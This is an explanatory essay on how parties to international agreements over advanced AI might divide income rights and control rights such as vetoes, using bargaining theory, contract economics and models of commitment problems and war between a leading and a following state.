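# Control rights and income sharing in agreements over advanced AI

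## What can the parties to an AI agreement share?

In an agreement over advanced AI, states, AI companies or public bodies settle who may build the most capable AI systems, under what conditions, and how to divide the gains. Most such agreements are only proposals. The companies and state projects that train these systems, called frontier developers, work in very few countries, mainly the United States and China. Other parties have things that those developers and their governments want, such as chip factories, customers, or a willingness not to compete. In exchange, they can ask for a share of the gains, a say in the decisions, or both.

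The parties to an AI agreement can share income rights and control rights. An income right is a claim to money or other material benefits, without any say in decisions. A government that receives 2% of an AI company's profits every year has an income right. A control right is a right to make, block or help make decisions, such as a vote, a veto, or a power to inspect a data centre and halt the work inside it. If the company needs the government's consent before it trains a larger model, the government has a control right, even if it receives no money.

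The distinction between control rights and income rights comes from the theory of property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), private ownership is best understood as a bundle of rights that may vary from case to case. In 1994, the philosopher John Christman proposed dividing this bundle into control rights and income rights. Weithman's review (1995) quotes his description of control rights as rights to "use, possess, manage, alienate, consume (destroy) and modify the owned asset", and of income rights as rights to "transfer and gain income from goods". For Christman, control rights protect the owner's autonomy, while income rights serve individual and social interests in the distribution of wealth.

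Weithman doubted that control rights and income rights can be separated so cleanly. The right to run a business on one's own land brings in income, but it also looks like a right to use the land as one pleases. The two overlap in AI as well, because a developer that sells access to a model earns money from it and, in doing so, decides who may use it and for what.

No agreement can list every decision in advance, so economists single out the residual control right, which is the right to decide whatever a contract or treaty leaves unsettled. AI agreements leave a lot unsettled because negotiators cannot specify today what should happen to a system whose abilities nobody has seen yet. A party that holds only an income right will have no part in those later decisions.

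### From cash to vetoes

Real offers mix the two kinds of right. The table runs roughly from pure income to pure control.

| What a party receives | Share of the gains | Say in the developer's decisions | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | Yes | None | Future payments only |
| Non-voting equity | Yes | None | Not easily |
| Monitored model access | Yes, in kind | None | Yes, at any time |
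| Model weights | Yes, in kind | None, but full use of the copy | No |
| Voting equity | Yes | A vote among other shareholders | Not easily |
| Seat on an advisory group | None | A hearing | Yes |
| Inspection rights | None | Information, and control if the inspector can halt work | Yes, by shutting inspectors out |
| Vote in a governing body | None by itself | Part of each decision | Only by breaking or changing the rules |
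| Veto | None by itself | Power to block | Only by breaking or changing the rules |

Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, don't fit the scale well. Whoever holds a copy gets no vote on what the developer builds next, but can use the model without anyone's permission. For a state with its own computing hardware, that freedom may be worth more than a seat on a committee.

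Economists often treat a veto and shared ownership as the same thing. According to *When Should Control Be Shared?*, a paper on the economics of ownership, this works when two parties face a single decision, because either one party decides, the other does, or both must agree. When there are several decisions, shared ownership can bundle rights that the parties could have assigned separately. For example, a state might hold a veto over the military use of a model but have no say in its price.

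A party can also use a veto to bargain for other things, including material gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scheme in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing hardware through an operating licence. States are expected to exercise this power rarely, but those that lag behind could use it as leverage to press the leaders to slow down or share technology. A party that sells its veto for a fixed payment therefore also gives up whatever it could have bargained for later.

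### Benefit sharing and power sharing

A second distinction sorts offers by their effect on the balance of power. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, asked what the US government could offer other states in return for agreements on who develops the next generation of AI systems and how states govern them. Benefit sharing, in Justen's terms, passes on gains from AI without significantly altering power between provider and recipient. Power sharing significantly empowers the recipient and so changes that relation. Justen groups the possible offers into four clusters:

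- Financial and resource benefits, such as aid, energy, infrastructure, or a percentage of the profits of an AI-driven index.
- Frontier AI benefits, chiefly monitored access to advanced US models.
- National security benefits, such as protection in a war, counter-terrorism support, or better defences against missiles and bioweapons.
- "Seats at the table", which range from invitations to conferences and ethics working groups to decision rights over the development and deployment of new models.

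The clusters do not line up with the two kinds of sharing. A seat in a working group is an ordinary benefit, but Justen counts a seat with significant decision-making power as power sharing. Model access divides in the same way. A provider can offer a narrow model built for healthcare, or a general one that is one to three generations old. It can also filter the outputs, slow the model down, monitor the recipient's use and cut off access at will. A provider that hands over the weights of a frontier model loses all of these controls. Justen lists weights as power sharing, along with offensive military technology and veto authority over key development and deployment decisions.

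Justen calls financial investment a prototype of benefit sharing, but also calls the distinction between benefit sharing and power sharing blurry, because a very lucrative payment that the giver cannot revoke starts to look like power sharing. Both the size of the payment and its irrevocability matter. A large income pays for chips, engineers, weapons and allies, so past some size it changes what the recipient can do to others, including the giver. A recipient has to keep the giver content if the giver can stop the payments. Otherwise, it can spend the money on a rival AI programme. A few hundred million dollars a year in aid would not change the balance of power between the United States and China, but a permanent claim on a tenth of American output would, even if it carried no voting rights.

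"Income" and "control" describe the form of a right, while "benefit" and "power" describe its consequences. The form of a right therefore does not determine whether it shares power. For example, a right to an enormous, irrevocable income shares power, while a seat on an advisory body that nobody listens to looks like a control right but shares no power.

### Three routes, three motives

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the options by the stage of production at which sharing occurs. The first option is to share the resources that go into AI: computing power, skilled people, data, and information about training methods. The second is to share access to finished systems, through applications, an interface on the developer's servers, or models that anyone may download.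 The third is to share the financial proceeds. Companies could pay these out directly, governments could tax AI profits and raise their foreign aid, or a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Dennis and colleagues do not specify who would vote those shares.

They also distinguish three motives for sharing. Some advocates want faster growth and development in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, which is a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and values without undue outside influence. The third motive is geopolitical. Leading states can use sharing to win partners and market share, to bring others into safety agreements, or to make losing an AI race look less damaging.

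Whether money is enough depends largely on why a country wants a share. Money is the most flexible thing the parties can share, since recipients can spend it on AI or on anything else. But Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of the GovAI report, warn that sharing proceeds may not address concerns about self-determination and participation in AI development. Money can satisfy a country that wants higher incomes, but a country that wants to shape the technology can use it for that purpose only to the extent that chips and expertise are for sale. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips.

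Access can reduce the recipient's control. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country might benefit materially from a foreign system while coming to rely on it for public services, after which the provider could threaten to withdraw it unless the country adopts certain policies. Partly for this reason, they propose "Sharing Governance", or representation in rule-making, as an additional form of benefit sharing. Other definitions stay closer to goods and money. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

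*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) was an early proposal to share income alone. AI firms would bind themselves, before any of them had a serious prospect of extreme profits, to donate part of such profits for the benefit of humanity. The marginal rate would rise from zero on profits below 0.1% of gross world product to 50% on profits above 10%. A firm earning $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion a year. The recipients would get no vote on what the firm builds, although *Democratising AI* (2023) counts the clause among the methods of "democratising" AI.

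### Who bargains with whom

The hardest bargain is between a leading state and its rival. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for striking it early. Suppose the United States and China race towards superintelligence and neither knows who will win. A guaranteed 20% of power and resources afterwards is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of having everything. The average share is the same, but the gamble leaves the state with nothing four times out of five. Both could therefore prefer a deal before the race is decided, but once one side has won, it has no incentive to share. Theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one side will later gain by breaking it.

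The example groups "power and resources" together, but a rival may care a good deal about which it gets. Justen considers a case in which the United States wants China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China might fear that the United States would later drop the agreement, keep complete control of the technology and give China little in return. It might even attack US data centres to prevent a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could break its promises with few consequences. Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would be enough to win China's agreement, but thinks credible power sharing might be. However, a veto written into the agreement is also a promise, and it needs some means of enforcement if the leading country is strong enough to ignore it.

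Allies ask for less because they usually risk less. The United States could give them monitored access to its best private models if they act at home against the spread of weaponised AI. It could offer Taiwan, which is important to the chip supply, more protection and money in return for a secure supply of inputs and tighter controls on exports to competitors.

Most countries are neither rivals nor indispensable suppliers, and they bargain from a weaker position. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and they consider the amount of control it would give these countries over emerging technologies politically contested. They do think some of these countries have leverage. India, for instance, is a very large market for AI companies and could make demands on its own terms.

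All of these depend on the bargain between governments and companies. Justen concedes that the gains from AI may continue to go mainly to firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in which case the US government would have little to offer abroad beyond extra tax revenue. That revenue can fund an income right, but a government cannot give an ally a veto over a model's release if the company alone decides on releases. The government would first have to acquire that power by law, by contract or by buying voting shares.

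Venture capital offers some evidence on how parties combine control and income rights when they are free to separate them. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied the contracts behind 213 investments in 119 young companies. The investors and founders allocated claims on cash, board seats, votes and liquidation rights separately, using devices such as non-voting stock. They often made these rights depend on the company's performance. If a company did badly, the investors took full control. If it did very well, they kept their claim on the cash and gave up most of their control. Overall, though, Kaplan and Stromberg found that the parties used financial incentives and control more as complements than as substitutes. Investors with majorities of the votes and the board were also more likely to tie the founder's equity to milestones.

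These venture investors had courts to enforce their contracts and got few private benefits from being in charge, so they would probably give up control more readily than a state would. They could also give it up once the company succeeded, whereas the other parties to an AI agreement have the most to fear if the developer succeeds far beyond expectations. An income right would then be most valuable but perhaps least secure. When, if ever, can an income right replace a control right, and when can a say in decisions make up for a smaller share of the income?

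## When is a share of the income enough?

The argument for taking money in place of a vote is that, if an agreement creates a gain, the parties can leave the decisions to whoever makes them best and pay the others for staying out. The size of the payment depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without an agreement. The surplus is the total gain over the disagreement point.

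### Dividing the surplus

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the standard account of how two parties divide a surplus. He assumed that they will not settle for a deal if another would leave both better off, that parties in identical positions gain equally, and that removing options they would not have chosen does not change the deal. Under these assumptions, they choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal.

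Suppose a leading AI state and a follower can share an income of 100 if they cooperate. Without a deal, the leader gets 50 and the follower gets 10. If the leader gets x and the follower gets y, they choose the split of 100 that maximises (x − 50)(y − 10), the product of their gains from the deal. This product is largest when each side gains 20, so the leader gets 70 and the follower 30. A split of 75 and 25 would give a product of 375 instead of 400.

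The follower gets slightly less if extra income matters less to it as it grows richer. Suppose its utility, a number for how much it values an outcome, is the square root of its income, while the leader still values every unit equally. The parties then maximise (50 − y)(√y − √10), which gives y = 250/9, so the follower gets about 27.8 and the leader 72.2. The follower values the first few units above 10 the most, so it has less reason to hold out for more. This disadvantage can reverse when the deal is risky, because a cautious follower will demand better terms if signing could leave it worse off than having no deal.

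Control, including votes and vetoes, matters in this calculation only if it changes the disagreement point. For example, the follower might own factories that make the leader's chips. If closing them would cut the leader's disagreement payoff from 50 to 30, the surplus rises to 60, and the leader gets 60 and the follower 40. A follower that signs away the factories before securing its payment loses those 10 extra units.

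The disagreement point also has to include any harm the parties would do to each other without a deal. Nash excluded such harm by assuming that neither party can affect the other without consent, which is clearly false in an AI race.

### When payments can settle everything

An example from Nash's paper shows what money adds to a bargain. Bill and Jack can swap possessions but have no cash. Under the product rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Jack gets the ball even though it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to him. If they had cash, and the numbers were money values, Bill could keep the ball. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and a cash payment would give each of them 9.

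If a follower takes a veto over the leader's training runs only because the leader has offered no cash, both might do better if the leader kept full control over the runs and paid the follower instead.

Payments can settle everything under four conditions:

- The parties can measure the income. This is harder than it sounds, because a developer that uses its best models internally may report little profit while becoming much more powerful.
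- They can enforce the promise to pay, even after one side has pulled far ahead.
- They can put a price on the harms that a decision might cause.
- None of them cares about relative power in itself.

When these conditions hold, it doesn't matter much who has the right to decide. *When Should Control Be Shared?* contains a version of this result for a company and its stakeholders, such as lenders or employees. If both sides know what is at stake, they carry out the good projects and drop the bad ones whoever holds the right to decide, and that right affects only who pays whom.

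Parties to corporate loans trade income for control. Loan contracts often contain covenants, which forbid the borrower to do certain things, such as selling assets, without the lender's approval. *When Should Control Be Shared?* cites research by Bradley and Roberts which found that lenders charge lower interest when the covenants are stricter. Lenders thus accept less income in return for more control, and vice versa. But lenders mostly want to get their money back, so we would expect them to give up a veto in return for more interest.

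### The large-pie argument

Advanced AI might make the surplus so large that the exact split hardly matters. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine an economy in which 5% of output would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year and provide futuristic healthcare. World output would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75 from its 2017 level, or about six doublings. They also imagine a state so rich that spending 0.1% of its GDP on foreign aid could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. In such an extreme case, it might not matter much whether the state gave 0.1%, 1% or 10%, as long as it gave something. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small number.

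The same point follows from the product rule. If the disagreement payoffs stay at 50 and 10 but the parties share 100,000 instead of 100, a follower that values every unit equally gets 49,980. A follower that has no use for more than 30 gets 30, and the leader keeps the other 99,970. The leader can satisfy this second follower with 0.03% of the total, and the follower has no reason to ask for a vote as well if its payments are secure.

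Growth might also make the parties less willing to fight over their shares. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2024) compares a pie that grows by 50% with one that grows a thousandfold. In the first case, each side still has a strong reason to grab 90% instead of half. In the second, the extra amount from grabbing 90% looks small beside the gain from an even split.

Drexler illustrates this with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. On that assumption alone, the gap in utility between a 50% share and a 90% share stays at about 0.59 units however large the total grows. Drexler admits this limitation in a note and relies instead on how the choice looks from today's position, arguing that most people would be far more eager to double an income of $100,000 than to double a windfall of $100 million.

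Logarithmic utility gives Drexler's argument more support when fighting is risky. Suppose two rivals each have half of the total now, and one that tries to seize 90% is left with what it has now if it fails. If the total grows by 50%, an even split adds 0.41 units of utility and a successful seizure adds 0.99, so the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of failure is above 59%. If the total grows a thousandfold, the gains are 6.91 and 7.50, and an 8% chance of failure makes the attempt not worthwhile.

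This shows that satisfying people would be cheap, but the winners would still have to pay. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that greater wealth will not make people give a larger fraction. Under the large-pie argument, though, 6% would be more than enough if it reached everyone who needed it.

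### Goals that money does not satisfy

Some goals are never satisfied. Forethought gives the example of a person who values 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or who collects galaxies for their own sake. The same is true of an ideology whose adherents want as many followers as possible. If two parties both have unlimited uses for the same resources, having more resources to divide gives them more to fight over, and they can gain little from trade.

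They can still gain a lot if they want different things. In another of Forethought's examples, people with ordinary moral views turn the Milky Way into their idea of utopia, while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take all the other galaxies, so each group gets nearly everything it wanted.

Some people have a few needs that are easy to meet, and beyond those they value every extra unit equally. Forethought suggests that if they bargain today, they might get most of what they want just by meeting those needs. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants are much harder to satisfy, which is a reason to settle income shares early.

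Positional goods, whose value depends on how much of them others have, are a harder problem. Military rank is the obvious example, since only one state can be the strongest. In the example of 100 units, the leader has five times the follower's income without a deal, but only 2.3 times with the 70–30 split. If military strength follows income, the deal makes the leader richer but cuts its relative advantage by more than half. The leader could insist on 83.3 and 16.7, which keeps the ratio at five to one. Both sides would then be richer, but a follower that wanted to catch up would be no closer to doing so. Making the total income a thousand times larger wouldn't help, because the ratio would stay the same.

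Drexler argues that enough growth can make large gaps in wealth compatible with a high standard of living for everyone, but he concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He also claims that good defences could keep states safe despite unequal resources, but leaves the details for further work. A state that fears its rival would want those details before giving up its veto. The two states could agree not to spend their new income on weapons, but they would then need a right to inspect each other and halt violations, which is a control right.

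Power may have diminishing returns as well. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. If states are similar, a little control could satisfy them, perhaps just enough to protect their own territory and institutions. But a right to income would not provide even that much control, and Bostrom and his colleagues favour a fairly wide distribution of power.

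### What shared control costs

A party that wants a say may still do better without one, because sharing control can leave less to divide. The most familiar problem is deadlock. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that owners with diverse interests find it hard to make decisions together, and that this is why a single group, such as investors or workers, usually owns a firm. *When Should Control Be Shared?* accepts that shared control has this problem but disputes the conclusion that firms avoid sharing it. Firms often give lenders, unions and shareholders vetoes over particular decisions.

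Shared control is also slow. Bostrom and colleagues expect events around superintelligence to move so fast that governments may need global arrangements much sooner than they can negotiate and ratify a treaty. A rule that ten governments must all consent could disastrously delay shutting down a dangerous system, though the governments may want that delay when deciding whether to start one.

A veto also allows hold-up, which means withholding consent to extract payment. *When Should Control Be Shared?* reports a study by Beneish and Press, which found that most firms that break a covenant based on their accounts get a waiver but pay substantially higher interest and fees for it. Part of the increase may reflect the greater risk of lending to a firm in trouble. Hold-up is not a decisive argument against vetoes, because although a minority with a veto can exploit the majority in companies with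 few shareholders, the majority usually has far more opportunities to exploit the minority. Venture capital contracts reduce the danger of deadlock with tie-breakers such as compulsory arbitration.

For AI, the most serious drawback of veto rights may be that they expose secrets. A state cannot judge whether a training run is safe without knowing something about its size, methods and security, and a rival would want to steal the same information. Adding veto holders lets more people see it. The holder of an income right needs only honest accounts, which reveal much less.

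### When stakeholders should get no veto

*When Should Control Be Shared?* models the tradeoff between deadlock and the damage a party can do when it decides alone. A manager proposes projects, and a stakeholder may or may not have a veto. The manager gets π + r from a project and the stakeholder gets π − r, where π is each side's equal share of the gain or loss and r is the amount the project shifts from the stakeholder to the manager. Both can tell a good project from a bad one. The manager always knows r, but the stakeholder only sometimes does.

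In this illustrative example, the manager is an AI developer and the stakeholder is a partner state. A good project creates 20 in total, so π is 10, and a bad one destroys 20, so π is −10. Each project also shifts value from the state to the developer, as a new model could by taking business from the state's own firms. The amount shifted is between 0 and 60, with every amount equally likely.

If the state has a veto, no bad project goes ahead. When the state knows r, every good project does, because the developer can offer the right compensation. When the state doesn't know r, the smallest payment it can accept without losing on average is 30. The developer pays this only if its own gain, 10 + r, is at least 30, so it drops the third of good projects with r below 20. These projects would have harmed the state least. Half of them would have benefited it, but the developer can't prove this.

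The deadlock comes from uncertainty about r, not its size. In the model, good projects always go ahead if the average shift exceeds the smallest possible shift by no more than the project's total gain. In the example, the difference is 30 and the gain is only 20. If every project's shift were between 40 and 60, the state would lose more from each project but would never block a good one, because it would know roughly what to charge.

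Without a veto, all the good projects go ahead, but so do many bad ones. The state could pay the developer to drop them, but the developer could then invent harmful projects just to collect the payments. In the model, undivided control therefore works only if something prevents such demands, as the law often does inside a country. American courts, for example, have ruled against a house buyer who tried to get a refund by threatening to resell to a purchaser whom the neighbours would not want.

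If the law rules out these payments, the developer goes ahead with any bad project that profits it. These are the projects with r above 10, which make up five-sixths of the bad ones. If the state never knows r, leaving the developer in sole control is better only when more than 71% of its proposals are good. If the state knows r half the time, the figure rises to 83%, because better information makes the veto less wasteful. *When Should Control Be Shared?* uses the same reasoning to explain why bank loans have stricter covenants than publicly traded bonds, since a bank knows more about the borrower than scattered bondholders do.

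The model supports leaving stakeholders without a veto in two situations. In the first, the manager's interests already match the total gain and the stakeholders disagree only about who gets what, as when a company chooses which customer to serve first. Vetoes would then only cause deadlock. An AI project deciding which member state gets computing time first is similar, if its managers favour no member.

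In the second situation, most proposals are good, their effects on stakeholders are hard to predict, and extortion is illegal. Some employee-owned firms fit this description. The employees hold all the stock, but a board that chooses its own successors runs the firm for their benefit. Closing one plant and expanding another affects the workers at each very differently, and giving each group a veto could paralyse the firm.

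Income shares can also make undivided control worse. In the example, the developer bears half of the 20 that a bad project destroys, and it goes ahead with five-sixths of the bad projects. If it bore the whole loss, it would go ahead with two-thirds. If the state took three-quarters of the gains and losses, the developer would go ahead with eleven-twelfths. A party that gives up its veto for a large percentage of the income therefore weakens the developer's reason to choose well. A fixed payment avoids this, as long as the developer can afford it. Lenders tend to insist on restrictive covenants when firms are likely to run into financial distress.

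The legal condition is hardest to meet between states, because no court can reliably stop a leading power from demanding money to refrain from a dangerous AI project. According to *When Should Control Be Shared?*, stakeholders need a share in a much wider set of decisions when there aren't some legal limits on whoever is in charge. The paper's model therefore gives more support to an income-only deal between a company and a government in the same legal system than to one between rival states.

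## Why would a party insist on control?

A party that wants only money may still refuse to sell its vote, because whoever makes the decisions can often change how much money there is and who gets it. Control then has instrumental value, meaning that the party wants it for the outcomes it secures, whether or not the party also enjoys being in charge.

### What the agreement leaves open

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) illustrates residual control rights with a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it. Both sides would gain from the extra copies and will probably agree on terms. But a printer who owns the press can refuse, and can therefore demand more of the profit than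 one who only operates the publisher's press.

AI agreements would have similar gaps. Suppose a treaty gives a follower a quarter of the profits from a model that the leader is about to train. The leader's engineers later use this model to design a much better one, which the treaty doesn't cover. The leader runs the data centre, so it decides whether to share the second model's profits, and the follower has to bargain for a share.

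Grossman and Hart assume that this later bargaining costs nothing, so the parties make the sensible decision whoever has control. But a party that expects to do badly in the later bargain has less reason to invest beforehand. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, illustrate this with a yacht. Its chef can learn, at a cost of 100, a cuisine that one rich customer values at 240 and nobody else will pay for. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to come to terms with both the skipper and the customer. An equal three-way split gives him 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the customer and the chef can replace the skipper, and the chef gets half of the 240. That gives him 120, which covers his cost. The same is true if the chef owns the yacht.

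A state that builds a power station for a foreign AI project spends its money first, and its return depends on how many others can later block the project. It therefore has a good reason to ask for ownership of the site, or at least for a guarantee that no third party will get a veto.

The same reasoning counts against giving several parties a veto. In Hart and Moore's model, no more than one party should have a veto over an asset, because each additional veto holder can claim part of the return on everyone else's investment. They add that this result may not hold when the parties invest together in a physical asset instead of in their own skills. If one of them owned the asset alone, the other would have no reason to contribute. Data centres and power stations are physical assets, so joint control over them is easier to defend than the basic model suggests.

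### How a profit share can shrink

Suppose a follower is entitled to 25% of the profits of an AI project that the leader controls. The project sells services worth 200 and has costs of 100, so the follower should receive 25. The leader can reduce this amount in several ways without refusing to pay.

| What the leader does | Reported profit | Follower receives | Leader receives in total |
|---|---|---|---|
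| Nothing | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Charges the project 40 for overheads it would have paid anyway | 60 | 15 | 85 |
| Sells services to its own companies for 60 less than they are worth | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Moves all the customers to a new company outside the agreement | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The follower could ask for 12.5% of the revenue instead, which also comes to 25. Then the extra overheads would make no difference, but the cheap sales would cut its payment to 17.5, and moving the customers would still cut it to zero.

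An auditor can find a false invoice, but many decisions that hurt the follower are ordinary business judgments. Grossman and Hart describe insurance agents who earn part of their pay as commissions when customers renew their policies. If the company owns the customer list and later raises prices in an agent's region, customers leave and the agent loses commissions for work he has already done, even though the company's accounts are accurate. If the agent owns the list instead, he can move his customers to another insurer.

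Grossman and Hart predict that insurance agents will own the client list where renewals depend heavily on the agent's service. This is often true of American property and casualty insurance, where agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums. In life insurance, where customers switch less, the figure was about 12%. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't rule out a rival explanation that Grossman and Hart discuss, in which companies that advertise heavily want to stop agents from taking customers elsewhere.

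Hart and Moore regard profit-sharing agreements as useless when the people in charge can take the revenue as perks or keep it out of the accounts. Even when everyone can verify the revenue, they expect such agreements to have limited value if a party can threaten to stop cooperating. For example, a leader that supplies the computing power for a joint project could threaten to withdraw it unless the follower accepts a smaller share.

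The leader may have this problem too. In another of Grossman and Hart's examples, a manager needs outside money for a project but could divert the returns to himself. The investors foresee this and hold back some of their funds, so he may have to give them control over some of the assets. Likewise, a leader that needs a follower's chips might give up less by offering a veto over asset transfers than by offering a larger percentage of the profits.

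Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton's *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992) treats control and cash as things a contract can assign separately. In their model, an investor wants only money, while a founder also values something she can't hand over, such as the satisfaction of running the business. If the founder makes the decisions, the investor may have to pay her so much to choose the profitable course that he doesn't get his money back. If the investor makes them, he may close the business even when she would lose more than he would gain, and a founder without money can't pay him to keep it open. When neither arrangement works, control can pass from one to the other depending on how the business is doing, much as it does in the venture capital contracts Kaplan and Stromberg studied.

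A poor state in an AI agreement is in a similar position to the founder. A decision by the leader may harm the state far more than it benefits the leader, but the state can't afford to pay the leader to decide otherwise. A right to make or block that decision would protect the state better than a right to offer money.

### When the leader can stop paying

The leader has so far kept to the agreement, at least on paper, but it might stop paying once it is strong enough. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses commitment problems to explain why rational states may go to war. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, points out that both states know this in advance. The declining state may therefore attack while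 it still can.

In Fearon's account, this can happen even when the two states know each other's aims perfectly. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

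The same problem limits what a leader can offer a follower to close the follower's AI programme. Suppose the two have a total of 100 to divide, and the follower values its own programme at 20. If the follower closes the programme and the leader breaks its promise, the follower gets nothing. If the leader keeps its promises with probability 0.8, a promised share of 25 is just enough, because 0.8 × 25 = 20. At a probability of 0.5, the leader has to promise 40. At 0.1, even a promise of the whole 100 is worth only 10, so the follower keeps its programme.

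Larger promises may also be less believable, since the leader saves more by breaking them. Suppose the probability that the leader pays falls by one percentage point for every unit it promises. A promise of 28 is then worth about 20 to the follower, a promise of 50 is worth 25, and a promise of 80 is worth only 16 because the leader would probably break it. No promise is worth more than 25, so a follower whose programme was worth 30 would turn down every offer of future income.

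The follower can also improve its terms by making its programme more valuable before negotiating. If the programme were worth 40 instead of 20 and the leader kept its promises with probability 0.8, the follower could ask for 50 instead of 25. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that states that expect a reward for slowing down may therefore speed up first.

### How large a shift in power breaks the deal?

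In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gave a condition under which such deals fail. The condition applies to any situation in which two parties divide a stream of benefits, can't bind themselves to future divisions, and can each secure a share by using force or another form of power, which destroys part of the benefits. Powell finds the same mechanism in studies of coups, civil wars and wars between states.

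Let M₁ be what the rising party can secure by using its power, M₂ what the declining party can secure, and B the value of the whole stream. The discount factor δ is how much a unit received next period is worth today. The deal fails if

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

The left side measures the coming shift in power from one period to the next. The right side is the surplus, which is what the parties save by not fighting. The deal fails when the shift is larger than the surplus.

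Suppose a leader and a follower can share 10 a year forever, and each values next year's 10 at 9 today. The stream is worth 100. Either can attack, but an attack destroys a fifth of the value and leaves the rest to the winner. If they are equally likely to win now, attacking is worth 40 to each, and the surplus from avoiding an attack is 20.

Now suppose the leader's chance of winning will rise to 70% next year. It could then get 56 by fighting, so it won't accept less than 56 of the 100. The follower can therefore count on at most 44, which is worth 39.6 today. The leader can also give the follower all 10 of this year's income, bringing the offer to 49.6. This is more than the 40 the follower would get by attacking, so a deal is possible.

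If the leader's chance will rise to 90%, it can get 72 next year, and the follower can count on only 28. Even if the leader gives up all of this year's income, its best believable offer is worth 35.2 to the follower today. That is less than the follower expects from attacking, so it attacks. The shift in power, 24.8, is larger than the surplus, 20. A permanent equal split would give each side 50, but the leader can't commit to it.

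Powell also shows that the more fighting destroys, the larger the shift in power must be for the deal to fail. If the parties care about the future almost as much as the present, the deal fails when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising party's chance of winning and d is the fraction of value that fighting destroys. When fighting destroys a fifth of the value, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make the deal fail. When it destroys half or more, no increase is large enough.

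A war between nuclear powers could easily destroy half of what they are fighting over, so in the model they have a strong reason to settle. Sabotage of data centres would probably destroy much less. If it destroyed 5%, an increase of just over 5 percentage points would break the deal. This assumes that sabotage can settle the contest, which it might not if the leader can rebuild. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war.

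A concession can itself cause the shift in power. Fearon studied states that bargain over things that make their owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights. As Powell describes the result, the weaker state keeps giving way and never fights if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. Fighting starts when one concession would cause a sudden jump. In Powell's version of the model, where fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the value, the jump has to be fairly large, at least 25 percentage points if fighting destroys a fifth.

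A follower might accept payment for a limit on the size of its models, and later for a limit on its chips, but refuse to close the last data centre that could train a competitive system. It might refuse even if it cared more about money than about data centres, because without that data centre it might have no way to make the leader keep paying for the earlier concessions.

Fearon notes that the rising state can sometimes make the deal workable by transferring some of the sources of its strength. European powers had a practice called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too. An AI leader could do something similar by sharing chips or model weights. Such a transfer reduces the coming shift in power, whereas a promise of future income does not.

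### Would a veto survive a decisive strategic advantage?

States have some reason to keep ordinary promises to each other, because a state that breaks them loses partners, trade or its reputation. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could build a record of keeping smaller promises about AI before it has to make large ones. But it also says that such methods may stop working late in the development of advanced AI. Its speculative examples of what the leader in AI might have by then include new weapons of mass destruction, enormous wealth, and technology that protects it from nuclear strikes. A leader with these could break almost any commitment with few consequences. Other states may refuse to sign once they believe, even wrongly, that this will happen.

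When parties expect to deal with each other again, they can normally keep an agreement going by threatening to punish whoever breaks it. That doesn't help much here. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Like a gunslinger who has been killed, a state that has permanently lost its ability to resist can't punish the other side.

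In the example of the follower's programme, the probability that a leader keeps its promises might fall from 0.8 to 0.1 as it nears a decisive strategic advantage. A veto that exists only on paper has the same weakness as a promised income, because a leader that can ignore a bill for 25 can also ignore a vote against its next model.

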